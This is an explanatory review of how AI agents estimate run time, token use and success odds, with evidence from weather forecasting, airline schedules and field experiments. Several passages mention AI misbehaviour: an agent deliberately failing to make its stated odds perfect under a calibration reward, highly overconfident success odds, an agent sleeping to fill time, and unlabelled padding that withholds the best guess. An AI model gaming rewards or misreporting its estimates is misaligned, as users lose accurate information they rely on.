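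The ranges can be very wide. Fable 5.1's forecasts typically missed by a factor of 2.6. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of actual times would fall within a factor of about 7 of the forecast, so a 15-minute forecast would become a range of roughly 2 to 105 minutes.

The 90% coverage is also only an average over all tasks. It could be 99% on short tasks and 60% on long ones. The average is reliable only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, so it may not hold for a new model or a new kind of work.

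Ouyang and colleagues used a related procedure. They trained models to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of token use, measured how far actual values fell outside these limits on separate tasks, and widened all the ranges accordingly. The widened ranges, predicted before a run, contained the true total 82% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges. The target was 90%, but the test used 48 different tasks, so luck may explain part of the shortfall.

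### Forecasts that follow the run

Once a run has started, its progress improves the forecast. After each model call, TokenCast forecasts the remaining tokens again and adds the tokens already used. Its most useful inputs then are the length of the last call's input, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls without progress. TokenCast was compared with other methods, including the agent's own estimates. Its error in forecasting the remaining tokens was on average 28% smaller than that of the best competing method, and it had the smallest error in all 24 combinations.

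In one example, GPT-5.4 repaired a bug in a data-analysis library. TokenCast first forecast that the run would use 195,000 tokens. The forecast rose to 282,000 when an incompatible library stopped the agent from reproducing the bug. It fell to 252,000 after the agent found a workaround and its checks passed. The run used 243,000 tokens, 38% of them after the checks passed, as the agent inspected its changes and prepared the submission.

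The updates took about 33 milliseconds per run, compared with a median running time of 129 seconds. Repeatedly asking the agent for its own forecast took far more computation, adding an average of 166,000 tokens per run in a simulation of budget limits.

To convert TokenCast's token forecast into minutes, a harness would have to account for generation speed and also for tool times, because a test program that hangs for ten minutes uses no tokens.

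### Training the agent on its results

A developer can also reward an agent for stating accurate odds. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as a reward for the confidence a model stated in a single answer. Hathidara extended this in October 2026 to tasks with many steps. At every step, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose an action and stated its odds of eventually completing the task. It made six attempts at each task, and each step earned

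1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated odds and *Y* is 1 if that attempt succeeded in the end and 0 if it failed. The agent also earned a reward for success.

An agent could make its forecasts perfect by failing on purpose and stating 0%, but it would score lower overall because it would give up the reward for success. If success and a perfect forecast are each worth 1, an honest agent with probability *p* of success expects *p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*², while one that fails deliberately gets only 1. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the success rate stayed at about 20%.

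The expected calibration error there fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. But much of this improvement came from learning how rare success was. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent had stated a 47.5% chance of success on average. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, which is little or no better.

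The evidence that training improved discrimination comes from the first three steps, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A separate check looked at the estimate given with the first action, before the agent had seen that action's result, which is useful to someone who wants an estimate at the start of a run. The untrained agent said 50% on every task. After training, its first estimates separated the tasks somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

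The training taught the ALFWorld agent which tasks were hard for it, but did not detectably help it tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In TextWorld, another text game, the agent got better at this during the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full run. Hathidara trained each version only once, and a 14-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gain in AUROC than the 7-billion one, so the size of the effect for frontier agents is unknown.

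In a separate test on recorded runs of an online shopping task, six rewards worked about equally well, including the plain distance between odds and outcome, which encourages exaggeration. The test compared them by AUROC, which measures only how well the odds rank the tasks. An agent can exaggerate all its odds and still rank its tasks correctly, so this result doesn't make that reward safe to use.

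### Measured reliability or the agent's own confidence?

Rabanser and colleagues propose testing whether users trust agents more appropriately when they see measured reliability figures instead of the agent's own statements. They haven't run the experiment.

When agents are very overconfident, there is a good case for using measured success rates instead of their own estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment with 100 bug fixes, giving each model's actual success rate as the estimate for every task would have produced Brier scores of 0.17 to 0.23 (lower is better). The best score from any agent's own estimates, made before or after the work, was 0.26. The comparison slightly favours the measured rates because they come from the same 100 tasks, but rates from 100 other tasks of the same kind would score only about 0.004 worse on average.

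Measured figures can also show whether a second attempt is worthwhile. Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their runs. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks, so its consistency is 1 and repeating a failed task is pointless. The second has a 60% chance on every task, so its consistency is about 0.04 over many runs. Three attempts by the second agent will produce at least one success 94% of the time, though the user still has to recognize it.

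However, the published figures come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no fixed set of tasks to which a failure rate could apply. A single rate also doesn't help the programmer decide which of today's fixes to check. An experiment on users should therefore test the measured rate, the agent's raw confidence, and the agent's confidence corrected against its own record of past results.

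## What do weather forecasts show about giving the public probabilities?

Weather forecasting is the best-studied case of experts giving the public probabilities. Forecasters issue new ones every day, everyone soon learns whether it rained, and millions of people with no training in statistics use the forecasts. American news media have reported the chance of rain since 1965.

### Forecasters' record with rain

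Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated.

Meteorologists also measure skill, which is how much a set of forecasts improves on always quoting the long-run frequency:

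skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts) / (Brier score of the long-run frequency).

Forecast skill is measured on a scale where always quoting the long-run frequency scores 0% and perfect forecasts score 100%. A sample of National Weather Service forecasts that Murphy and Winkler examined scored about 31%. Claude Opus 4.5's best forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment scored about −30%.

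Other published forecasts were less reliable. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the American broadcaster's forecasts with the weather at 42 places over 14 months. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but lower ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. From April to September, same-day forecasts averaged 26%, but it rained 18% of the time.

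Bickel and Kim suggest this bias came from the channel's software. Forecasters there edited a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. An algorithm then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. It counted everything up to 29% as dry weather, so it seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly the same. A broadcaster also has a motive for this bias, since viewers probably mind getting soaked unexpectedly more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. But Bickel and Kim don't describe the bias as deliberate, so it isn't a clear case of padding, where a forecaster shifts an estimate to the safe side on purpose.

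The forecasts for a week or more ahead, which the staff rarely edited, were worse. For eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain about a quarter of the time and a 50% chance less than 1% of the time. Its skill was −12%. Rain is harder to predict that far ahead, but forecasts can still be well calibrated if they stay close to the long-run frequency. A harness could introduce similar errors if it rounds an agent's odds or converts them into labels, so developers should check the calibration of the figure users see.

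### A probability of what?

People can misread even a well-calibrated forecast if they don't know what it refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in five cities who were asked what that phrase means. The standard meaning is that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain 30% of the time, and others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. Several people said in their own words that it meant three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

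Although the "time" and "region" answers both imply that it will definitely rain, choosing them made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, people who understood the forecast correctly said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain was at least 56%, compared with 54% for the "time" group and 51% for the "region" group. People who had spent a larger share of their lives with rain probabilities were only slightly more likely to choose the correct answer (a correlation of 0.2).

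The survey may exaggerate the confusion. Juanchich and Sirota (2019), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, argue that the wording of such questions affects the answers. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, report that the vast majority of people chose the correct answer when it was worded as a given percentage of simulations predicting rain.

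Other misunderstandings do more harm. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients have such problems. Many patients thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

"An 80% chance of success" is just as ambiguous. A user could think the agent will finish 80% of the work, or that 80% of the tests will pass. Agents sometimes estimate figures like these, such as the test scores that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for. The agent can avoid the confusion by naming the event and the reference class: "On 8 out of 10 bug fixes like this one, all the project's tests pass."

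An agent also has to choose the right event to give a probability for. In a 1980 survey of 79 people in Oregon, 56% thought a rain probability referred to rain anywhere in the forecast area, while 39% correctly chose rain at a particular point, such as their own house. Rain somewhere in the area is at least as likely as rain at one particular house. Likewise, "80% that the tests pass" could make a user too optimistic about whether the fix will be acceptable.

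### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a programmer has to release a new version this afternoon, and an agent is still fixing a bug in it. She can spend 20 minutes preparing a version without the affected feature. If she skips this and the fix fails, she will lose two hours.

| | Fix works | Fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares a fallback | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Doesn't prepare | 0 minutes | 120 minutes |

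Call the cost of the precaution *C*, the loss it prevents *L*, and the chance of failure *p*. Preparing always costs *C*, while not preparing costs *pL* on average. Preparing is therefore cheaper when *C* < *pL*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

Meteorologists call this kind of choice a cost-loss problem. She should prepare if the chance of failure is higher than *C*/*L*, which here is 20/120, or about 17%. If the agent has an 80% chance of success, not preparing loses her an average of 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes, which is more than the 20 minutes preparing takes, so she should prepare. At 90%, not preparing loses her an average of 12 minutes, so she should take the risk.

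*L* is only the loss that the precaution prevents. If she would still lose an hour to a failed fix even with the fallback ready, the fallback saves only 60 minutes, and the threshold rises to 20/60, or 33%. The rule minimizes the average time lost over many decisions, so someone who couldn't tolerate the loss even once should prepare at a lower chance of failure.

Errors in the odds matter only when they change the decision. If the agent states a 90% chance of success but the real chance is 60%, the programmer skips the fallback and loses an average of 48 minutes instead of 20. If it states 75%, she prepares the fallback anyway and loses no extra time. The Weather Channel's bias likewise harmed people whose decisions it changed. If a precaution costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, a person should take it when the chance of rain is above 10%. When the channel forecast a 20%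 chance, the real chance was 5.5%, so that person would have taken the precaution and spent nearly twice what they would have lost on average by doing nothing.

The thresholds differ from user to user, and an agent usually doesn't know them. A colleague who can undo a bad release in five minutes might not need a fallback at all, so the agent can't give both people the same advice even though it can give them the same odds.

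### The road-salting experiments

Most people don't calculate *C*/*L*, so probabilities may not improve their decisions. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 304 participants, mostly students, managed a town's roads for 120 simulated winter nights. Each night they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They could win a few real dollars by playing well. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

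Everyone saw a temperature forecast, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule. A third also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, and a fourth saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The forecasts were fairly accurate in one half of the game, and their errors were twice as large in the other half.

The table covers participants who had the accurate forecasts first. The extra cost is how much more their choices would cost on average than the best possible choices.

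| Forecast | Extra cost per night, accurate half | Extra cost per night, inaccurate half | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Both groups given probabilities made significantly better decisions than the group given only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Advice alone made no significant difference to decisions or trust.

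The probabilities helped partly because they contained information the temperature forecast left out. In the inaccurate half, the temperature forecasts stayed the same, but the average chance of frost rose from 25% to 36%. On nights when salting was the right choice in both halves, participants who saw probabilities salted more often as the risk rose (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the others salted slightly less often (58%, down from 63%).

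Probabilities had a more limited effect on trust. They raised it overall, but there is no clear evidence that they protected it from bad forecasts. Trust fell in the inaccurate half, and the fall did not differ significantly between the groups. When the inaccurate half came first, probabilities had no significant effect on decisions or trust. Trust ratings rose from 2.02 to 2.36 when the forecasts improved, compared with 2.86 for people who saw the accurate forecasts first. This suggests a partial recovery, although LeClerc concludes that lost trust could not be regained. If an agent's first several estimates are bad, users may therefore discount its later, better ones.

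Probabilities didn't help with every decision. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't, although salting was the better choice. They probably thought the chance was too small to worry about. Only 2 of the 155 participants who saw probabilities described anything like the cost-loss rule. The participants who reported a cutoff for salting put it at about 27% to 31% on average, well above the correct 17%.

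Advice could in principle correct this, and LeClerc tried to make it more convincing. In a second experiment, with 169 participants, some read the mathematics behind the advice and others read why it would save money in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or the average cost of decisions, though people with advice made somewhat fewer mistakes near the 17% threshold. In a third experiment, with 178 participants, people who saw both advice and a probability made decisions that would cost an average of $1,034 to $1,054 per night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc recommends this combination, but no group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the advice added anything.

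An agent could instead help users apply the rule to their own costs. If the chance of failure is 20%, preparing is worthwhile when the loss from a failure is more than 1/0.2 = 5 times the cost of preparing. The agent could tell the programmer, "There's a 20% chance this fix fails the tests. A fallback is worth preparing if a failure would cost you more than five times as much as the fallback." LeClerc's experiments didn't test this wording.

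### False alarms

Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If the chance of failure is 20%, the programmer's fallback is wasted four times out of five. In the accurate half of LeClerc's game, the advice was to salt on 42 of 60 nights, and 25 of those 42 nights had no frost. On average, participants stopped following the advice after only three nights.

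People may have stopped listening because of the false alarms. The earlier research that LeClerc reviews is divided. Residents of hurricane areas often cite past false alarms when they explain why they ignored an evacuation order, and drivers obey a warning system more when it gives fewer false alarms. But most people who have evacuated unnecessarily say they would evacuate again, and the main objection of some residents who stay is that official warnings ignore their circumstances. People also tolerate false alarms better when they can see what caused them.

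LeClerc then varied the number of false alarms directly, in an experiment also published as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). The 388 participants played a 60-night version of the game with a $5,000 penalty, so the correct threshold for salting was a 20% chance of frost. The advice to salt appeared at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance, depending on the group, and half the groups with advice also saw the probability. Frost came on 18 nights. The costs in the table are the average nightly costs expected from participants' decisions, and the trust ratings combine the groups with and without probabilities.

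| Advice to salt starts at | False alarms | Frosts missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.33 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.63 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.74 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.76 | $1,042 | $997 |

People trusted the advice more when it gave fewer false alarms, even at the 40% threshold, where it missed 11 of the 18 frosts. Their trust was therefore a poor guide to how useful the advice was. A developer who adjusts an agent's warnings to maximize user ratings could end up with an agent that warns too rarely.

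Among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on their decisions, their trust or how often they followed it. But adding the probability to the 20% advice reduced the average cost from $1,050 to $991, and people followed the advice more often. Their trust also rose, but not quite significantly. The experiment can't rule out a larger cry-wolf effect, because 53% to 68% of the warnings were false in every group.

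An agent's warnings can be false alarms too, since Claude's odds also fell during bug fixes that went on to succeed. If an agent warns the user, it makes sense to give the odds and the reason, for example that it can't reach the database the tests need. The user can then see why the warning was reasonable even if the fix works.

### How far the findings apply to agents

For their review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), Ripberger and colleagues collected 327 studies on communicating probabilities, many from outside weather forecasting. Nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with single-value forecasts found that probabilities improved decisions, trust or understanding. Percentages and frequencies worked about equally well overall, as they did in the road-salting game. The review concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters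 present them well.

Ripberger and colleagues cite studies in which people judged a forecast to be more accurate when it gave a higher number, so a 70% chance of sun seemed more accurate than a 30% chance of rain. An agent that reports an 80% chance of success might therefore seem more reliable than one that reports a 20% chance of failure. A later memorandum from the US weather agency NOAA, *Tailoring Probabilistic Information to Community Needs*, also warns that too much probabilistic information can overwhelm people.

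There is less evidence about how the effects differ between people. In the studies of numerical formats, participants rarely represented the American population, and differences between audiences were the least-studied of the review's main topics. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that the benefits don't depend on higher education. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) found that people who were better with numbers made better decisions. Both can be true if probabilities help most people but some use them better than others.

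A bigger problem for agents is that the probabilities in LeClerc's game were calibrated by design, so the experiments only support giving people accurate odds. A programmer who applied the cost-loss rule to Gemini 3 Pro's 99% odds on bug fixes would almost never prepare a fallback, even though most of those fixes failed.

Weather forecasters also stay calibrated more easily because they learn the next day whether it rained, and because the atmosphere changes slowly enough for old records to remain useful. Agents usually have neither advantage, and a flaw in their work may take weeks to appear.

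An agent and its user can both change how a run turns out, whereas forecasters don't affect the weather. If an agent gives itself a 40% chance of success, the user might add instructions that improve the odds, or cancel the task. Meteorologists can record whether it rained however people respond to the forecast, but a cancelled task has no result to compare with its forecast, so the harness's log would mostly contain results for tasks that looked promising.

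## Should an agent add a safety margin to its time estimate?

An agent should often quote a later time than its best guess, because a late result usually causes the user more trouble than an early one. This padding can mislead the user if the agent doesn't explain what the quoted time means.

Suppose the programmer hands the agent a bug at 3:00 and wants to tell a customer when the fix will be ready. The customer has to wait if the agent finishes late, whereas an early fix sits unused for a few minutes.

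### The best time to quote

Suppose each minute late costs *b* and each minute early costs *a*. Let *F* be the share of runs that end by the quoted time. If the agent quotes one minute later, the runs that had already ended by then are one more minute early, which costs *a* each. The other runs are one minute less late, which saves *b* each. Quoting later is therefore worthwhile as long as

*b*(1 − *F*) > *aF*, or *F* < *b*/(*a* + *b*).

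The best time to quote is the one by which a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of runs have ended, where *a* is the harm from each minute a task finishes early and *b* is the harm from each minute it finishes late. If a minute late is three times as bad as a minute early, that share is 3/(1 + 3), so the agent should quote the 75th percentile. If the two are equally bad, it should quote the median, and if finishing early is worse, it should quote a time before the median.

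The next table applies this to the log of 20 bug fixes and shows the average penalty per run, counting each early minute as 1.

| Quoted time | Late costs the same | Late costs 3 times as much | Late costs 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (median) | 10.9 | 29.8 | 86.5 |
| 15 minutes (75th percentile) | 12.4 | 27.8 | 74.0 |
| 32 minutes (90th percentile) | 23.1 | 32.2 | 59.5 |

The 15-minute quote is the best in the middle column and not the worst in any column. A developer who doesn't know how bad a late finish is for each user could reasonably start with the 75th percentile.

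The rule is based on every late minute being equally bad, which isn't true of a fixed deadline. If the programmer's train leaves in 20 minutes, she needs to know that 16 of the 20 runs finished within that time. If the agent quotes 32 minutes, she might give up on a fix that has an 80% chance of being done in time.

Labelling the estimate with its probability can prevent this kind of misunderstanding. The programmer would probably take "I'll finish at 3:15" as the agent's best guess, which is actually 3:10. If the agent says "There's a 75% chance I'll finish by 3:15", she can see that the time includes a margin, and she can allow more time if being late would be especially bad. A developer can also check whether the agent meets its 75% estimates about 75% of the time.

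### How airlines came to pad their schedules

Airlines face the same choice when they publish a timetable. A longer scheduled flight takes up more of the passengers' day and raises crew costs, while a late one annoys passengers and disrupts later flights. Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, modelled the choice with a cost *c* for each scheduled minute and a cost *l* for each late minute. The best share of flights to have on time is then

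(*l* − *c*)/*l*.

This is the percentile rule with different symbols. Each minute early costs the airline *c*. Each minute late costs *l*, but the airline saved *c* by not scheduling that minute, so the net cost is *l* − *c*.

Zhang and colleagues compared scheduled and actual durations for 43 million US flights from 1997 to 2017, on routes that the same airlines had served throughout. Scheduled durations rose by 8.1%, while actual durations rose by about half as much. They defined padding as the scheduled duration minus the route's average over the previous two years. Padding grew from 1.5% to 4.6% of the scheduled duration, or from about 2 minutes to 7 on an average flight.

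Delta's flights from Albuquerque to Atlanta took an average of 170 minutes in 1997, and the timetable allowed 167. In 2017 they took an average of 174 minutes, and the timetable allowed 183.

An airline may add padding to its schedule because flights have become less predictable or because it wants to be on time more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 95% of the increase in padding to the second reason. The distinction also matters for agents, because a 75th-percentile quote will usually move further from the median when running times become more variable, even if the developer is no more cautious than before.

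The model explains more than 99% of the variation in scheduled durations, but this is weak evidence that airlines follow the percentile rule. Long routes take longer than short ones, so a route's average duration already predicts its schedule well. The airlines' on-time targets aren't evidence for the rule either, because the researchers assumed the rule when they calculated each target from the airline's schedules.

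Public statistics give airlines a reason to pad their schedules. As Forbes, Yuan and Lederman (2018) note in *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?*, the US Department of Transportation has required large domestic airlines to report their on-time performance since 1987. An airline can improve its on-time record by scheduling more time for its flights, without flying any faster. A developer who judged an agent by how often it finished within its quoted time would create the same incentive. A score that also penalizes each minute the agent finishes early, like the one in the table above, avoids this.

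The average arrival delay on the routes that Zhang and colleagues studied fell only slightly, from 11.7 minutes in 1997 to 11.2 in 2017. Flights left later and took longer in 2017, so delays would probably have grown without the padding.

Airlines haven't always padded their schedules. Mayer and Sinai's *Why Do Airlines Systematically Schedule Their Flights to Arrive Late?* found, from data on nearly 67 million flights between 1988 and 2000, that airlines scheduled flights for well under the time they were expected to take. According to Zhang and colleagues, the airlines did this to keep wage costs down. By 2017, airlines were allowing more than the historical average on 88% of the flights studied. In both periods, airlines chose the margin partly on the basis of their own costs. A developer choosing the margin for an agent's estimates can also have interests that differ from the user's.

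### When a longer quote drives customers away

The airline study also suggests that customers dislike long quotes. Airlines tended to shorten their scheduled durations on a route when a competitor entered it and lengthen them when one left. This would make sense if passengers who have a choice care more about a short scheduled flight than about punctuality. But airlines may enter and leave routes for reasons that also affect schedules, so the evidence is indirect.

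In *Sooner or Later?*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect more directly through an experiment with Collage.com, an online retailer of products printed with customers' photos. They changed the delivery times shown on the website, but not how fast the parcels travelled. The data covered 212,340 transactions in 7,090 cities.

Promising delivery one day sooner raised sales by 0.73% and profits by 2.0%. Promising it one day later lowered both by similar amounts. But the faster promises also led to more returns, and fewer customers bought again. A retailer that looked only at immediate sales would therefore make promises that were too optimistic.

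An agent can lose users in the same way. If the programmer could fix the bug herself in 25 minutes, she might hand it over after a quote of 15 minutes but not after a quote of 32. The percentile rule ignores such lost tasks, because it counts only early and late minutes on tasks the agent gets. The risk of losing users could also tempt a developer to quote times that are too short, especially if users can easily switch to another agent. A labelled estimate helps with this too, because the programmer can see that the agent will probably finish before she could, even if it sometimes takes much longer.

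Customers can also leave after they start waiting. *Delay Information in Virtual Queues* (Yu, Zhang and Zhou, 2022) reports an experiment on cancellations across 1,425,745 rides on a ride-hailing platform. A third of the rides had a neutral estimate of the wait, a third a shorter one and a third a longer one. The experiment covered both the size of the first estimate and its progress during the wait, because padding affects both. A longer estimate looks worse at first but has further to fall during the same wait, so customers see it updated more often.

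Hospital patients are less able to go elsewhere. *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on giving patients information about their wait. Patients were most satisfied when the researchers moderately overestimated their wait by quoting the 70th percentile, according to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*. The percentile rule would give that quote if a minute late were about 2.3 times as bad as a minute early.

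This is the best evidence here that a margin can please people who are waiting. The margin was modest, since a 70th-percentile quote is still too short for three patients in ten. Satisfaction is only part of what matters to an agent's user. Patients in a waiting room can do little with an estimate, but a programmer who expects to wait half an hour may start another job, leaving the fix unused if it is finished early.

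### Broken, kept and exceeded promises

If early results always delighted people, an agent could please its users by promising as little as possible. In experiments published in 2014, the behavioural scientists Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley tested how much credit people give for exceeding a promise. Gneezy told PsyPost that the idea came from Amazon parcels, which kept arriving earlier than promised without making her feel grateful.

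Chicago Booth describes one experiment in which 60 students could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40 puzzles. They didn't have time to solve all 40, so each student had a helper who promised to solve 10. The researchers had secretly told some helpers to solve only 5 and others to solve 10 or 15. Across the experiments, people judged broken promises much more harshly than kept ones, but gave little or no extra credit for exceeding a promise.

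Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* gives participants' ratings of their happiness, on a scale from −5 to 5, both at the time and when thinking back.

| Promise | At the time | Thinking back |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | −3 | −2 |
| Kept | 4 | 3 |
| Exceeded | 3 | 3.5 |

These results support a small margin more than a large one. Suppose a run takes 12 minutes. If users react as the participants did, they will be much happier with an agent that quoted 15 minutes and kept its promise than with one that quoted 10 and broke it. An agent that quoted 32 minutes and greatly exceeded its promise would make them only about as happy as the one that quoted 15.

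However, the puzzle experiment doesn't test padding. The helpers all made the same promise and then did different amounts of work, whereas an agent that pads does the same work but promises less. A student whose helper had promised only 5 puzzles might have been disappointed from the start, like the customers who saw a later delivery date and didn't buy.

It's also unclear whether users treat an agent's estimate as a promise. In another experiment, Gneezy found that people are happier when a result exceeds their expectations than when it meets them, according to Time. She explains the difference by saying that people see promises as social contracts. If the programmer hears "about 15 minutes" as a forecast, she may be pleased when the fix arrives after 10. That would also fit the hospital result, since patients probably regard a quoted wait as a forecast. "I'll be done by 3:15" sounds more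 like a promise than "I expect to finish around 3:10", so it needs a larger margin.

### Why margins can fail

Users can learn to discount padded estimates. In Cui and colleagues' model, online shoppers expect a parcel before the promised date if the retailer usually delivers early, and after it if the retailer usually delivers late.

Suppose an agent expects a task to take 10 minutes and always quotes 15. Regular users will eventually plan for 10 minutes, and the margin will no longer protect them. If the developer responds by quoting 22 minutes, regular users will adjust again, while new users will take the 22 minutes literally. If the padding varies from task to task, users can't correct for it. Users don't need to correct a time labelled "75% likely" if it is calibrated, because about three in four tasks will finish within the quoted time.

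Margins can also compound when one agent plans around another's estimate. Suppose a testing agent expects to need 10 minutes and quotes 15 to be safe. The coding agent that called it treats 15 minutes as the best guess and adds another 50%, and then the harness does the same. After three 50% margins, the user sees an estimate of 34 minutes instead of 10. If the testing agent had labeled its estimate as including a margin, the coding agent would have known not to treat it as a best guess.

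Adding up cautious estimates for consecutive tasks makes the total too cautious. If the programmer queues 20 bug fixes like those in the log and allows 32 minutes for each, her plan lasts 640 minutes. If the runs are independent, the queue will take longer than that only about 1% of the time, and about 500 minutes would be enough for a 90% chance of finishing.

For a short queue, the same method can allow too little time. Four fixes at 32 minutes each come to 128 minutes, but the queue will take longer than that about one time in six, because a single 105-minute run uses up most of the allowance. So it's better to work out the whole queue's running time from the records and choose one percentile for the total.

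Another objection comes from Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. An agent that sees a padded estimate might keep checking its work until the time is up. GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept to fill a period that a user had requested, though agents may not react the same way to an estimate, since it isn't a request. A harness can avoid the risk by adding any margin after the agent has given its best guess and showing the padded estimate only to the user.

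The most practical objection to adding a margin is that current agents already overestimate how long many tasks will take. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts exceeded the actual running time on 83% of tasks. By the percentile rule, such forecasts would suit a user who considers finishing a minute late about five times as bad as finishing a minute early. If the user considers it only three times as bad, the harness should shorten Sol's forecasts. For example, it should quote about 11 minutes when Sol forecasts 15, assuming Sol's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

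Fable 5.1's forecasts were too high on 63% of tasks and Astra's on 66%, so both agents' forecasts would need to be somewhat longer to reach the 75th percentile. Adding 50% to every agent's estimate would therefore help some users but make Sol's estimates even worse. The harness should first correct each agent's forecasts using its records, then choose a percentile.

### Is unlabelled padding dishonest?

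An unlabelled margin need not deceive people who know to expect it. Experienced travellers know that airline timetables include some slack, and colleagues who know each other's habits can allow for estimates padded out of politeness or caution. But an agent's users have no such shared convention, particularly if they are new to the agent or the developer changes the margin without telling them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that by default they should not mislead users with false statements or by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". An agent that expects to finish at 3:10 but mentions only 3:15 may be withholding such information. The five-minute difference matters if the programmer would have waited at her desk for 10 minutes but starts another job because she expects to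 wait 15. A larger difference matters more, such as when the agent says 3:32.

The document also rules out white lies. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. The reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" counts as a violation because the model would be lying to reduce his anxiety. An agent that invents a later finishing time to spare its user disappointment has a similar motive, even though it errs on the cautious side, like the Weather Channel's inflated rain chances.

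However, a developer can override this default with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. The default also applies to the model's own statements, so it doesn't directly cover a margin that the harness adds afterwards. That margin would mislead the user just as much, and the developer would be responsible.

In the announcement of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty". For time estimates, such a standard would favour giving the agent's best guess, or a later time with an explanation. A 75th-percentile time is just as honest as a median when the user knows what it is.

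The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, however, tells models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. A labelled estimate such as "75% likely by 3:15" would therefore go against the default, but a round number or a range would not. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

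A developer who wants percentages can ask for them in the agent's instructions. Otherwise, the agent can give its best guess and the margin separately in plain words: "I expect to finish around 3:10, but I'd tell the customer 3:15 in case a test fails."

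## When is a range better than a single number, and how wide should it be?

A range is more useful than a single number when the user would act differently at its two ends. If a bug fix will take between 9 and 11 minutes, the programmer waits at her desk either way, so "10 minutes" is enough. If it could take anywhere from 10 to 40 minutes, she needs the range, because she might wait for a short run but start another job during a long one. Choosing the width is hard because a wider range is more likely to include the actual time but helps her less.

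### Being right or being informative

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes choosing the width of a range as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They knew that the true number was 159, yet 90% preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the answer.

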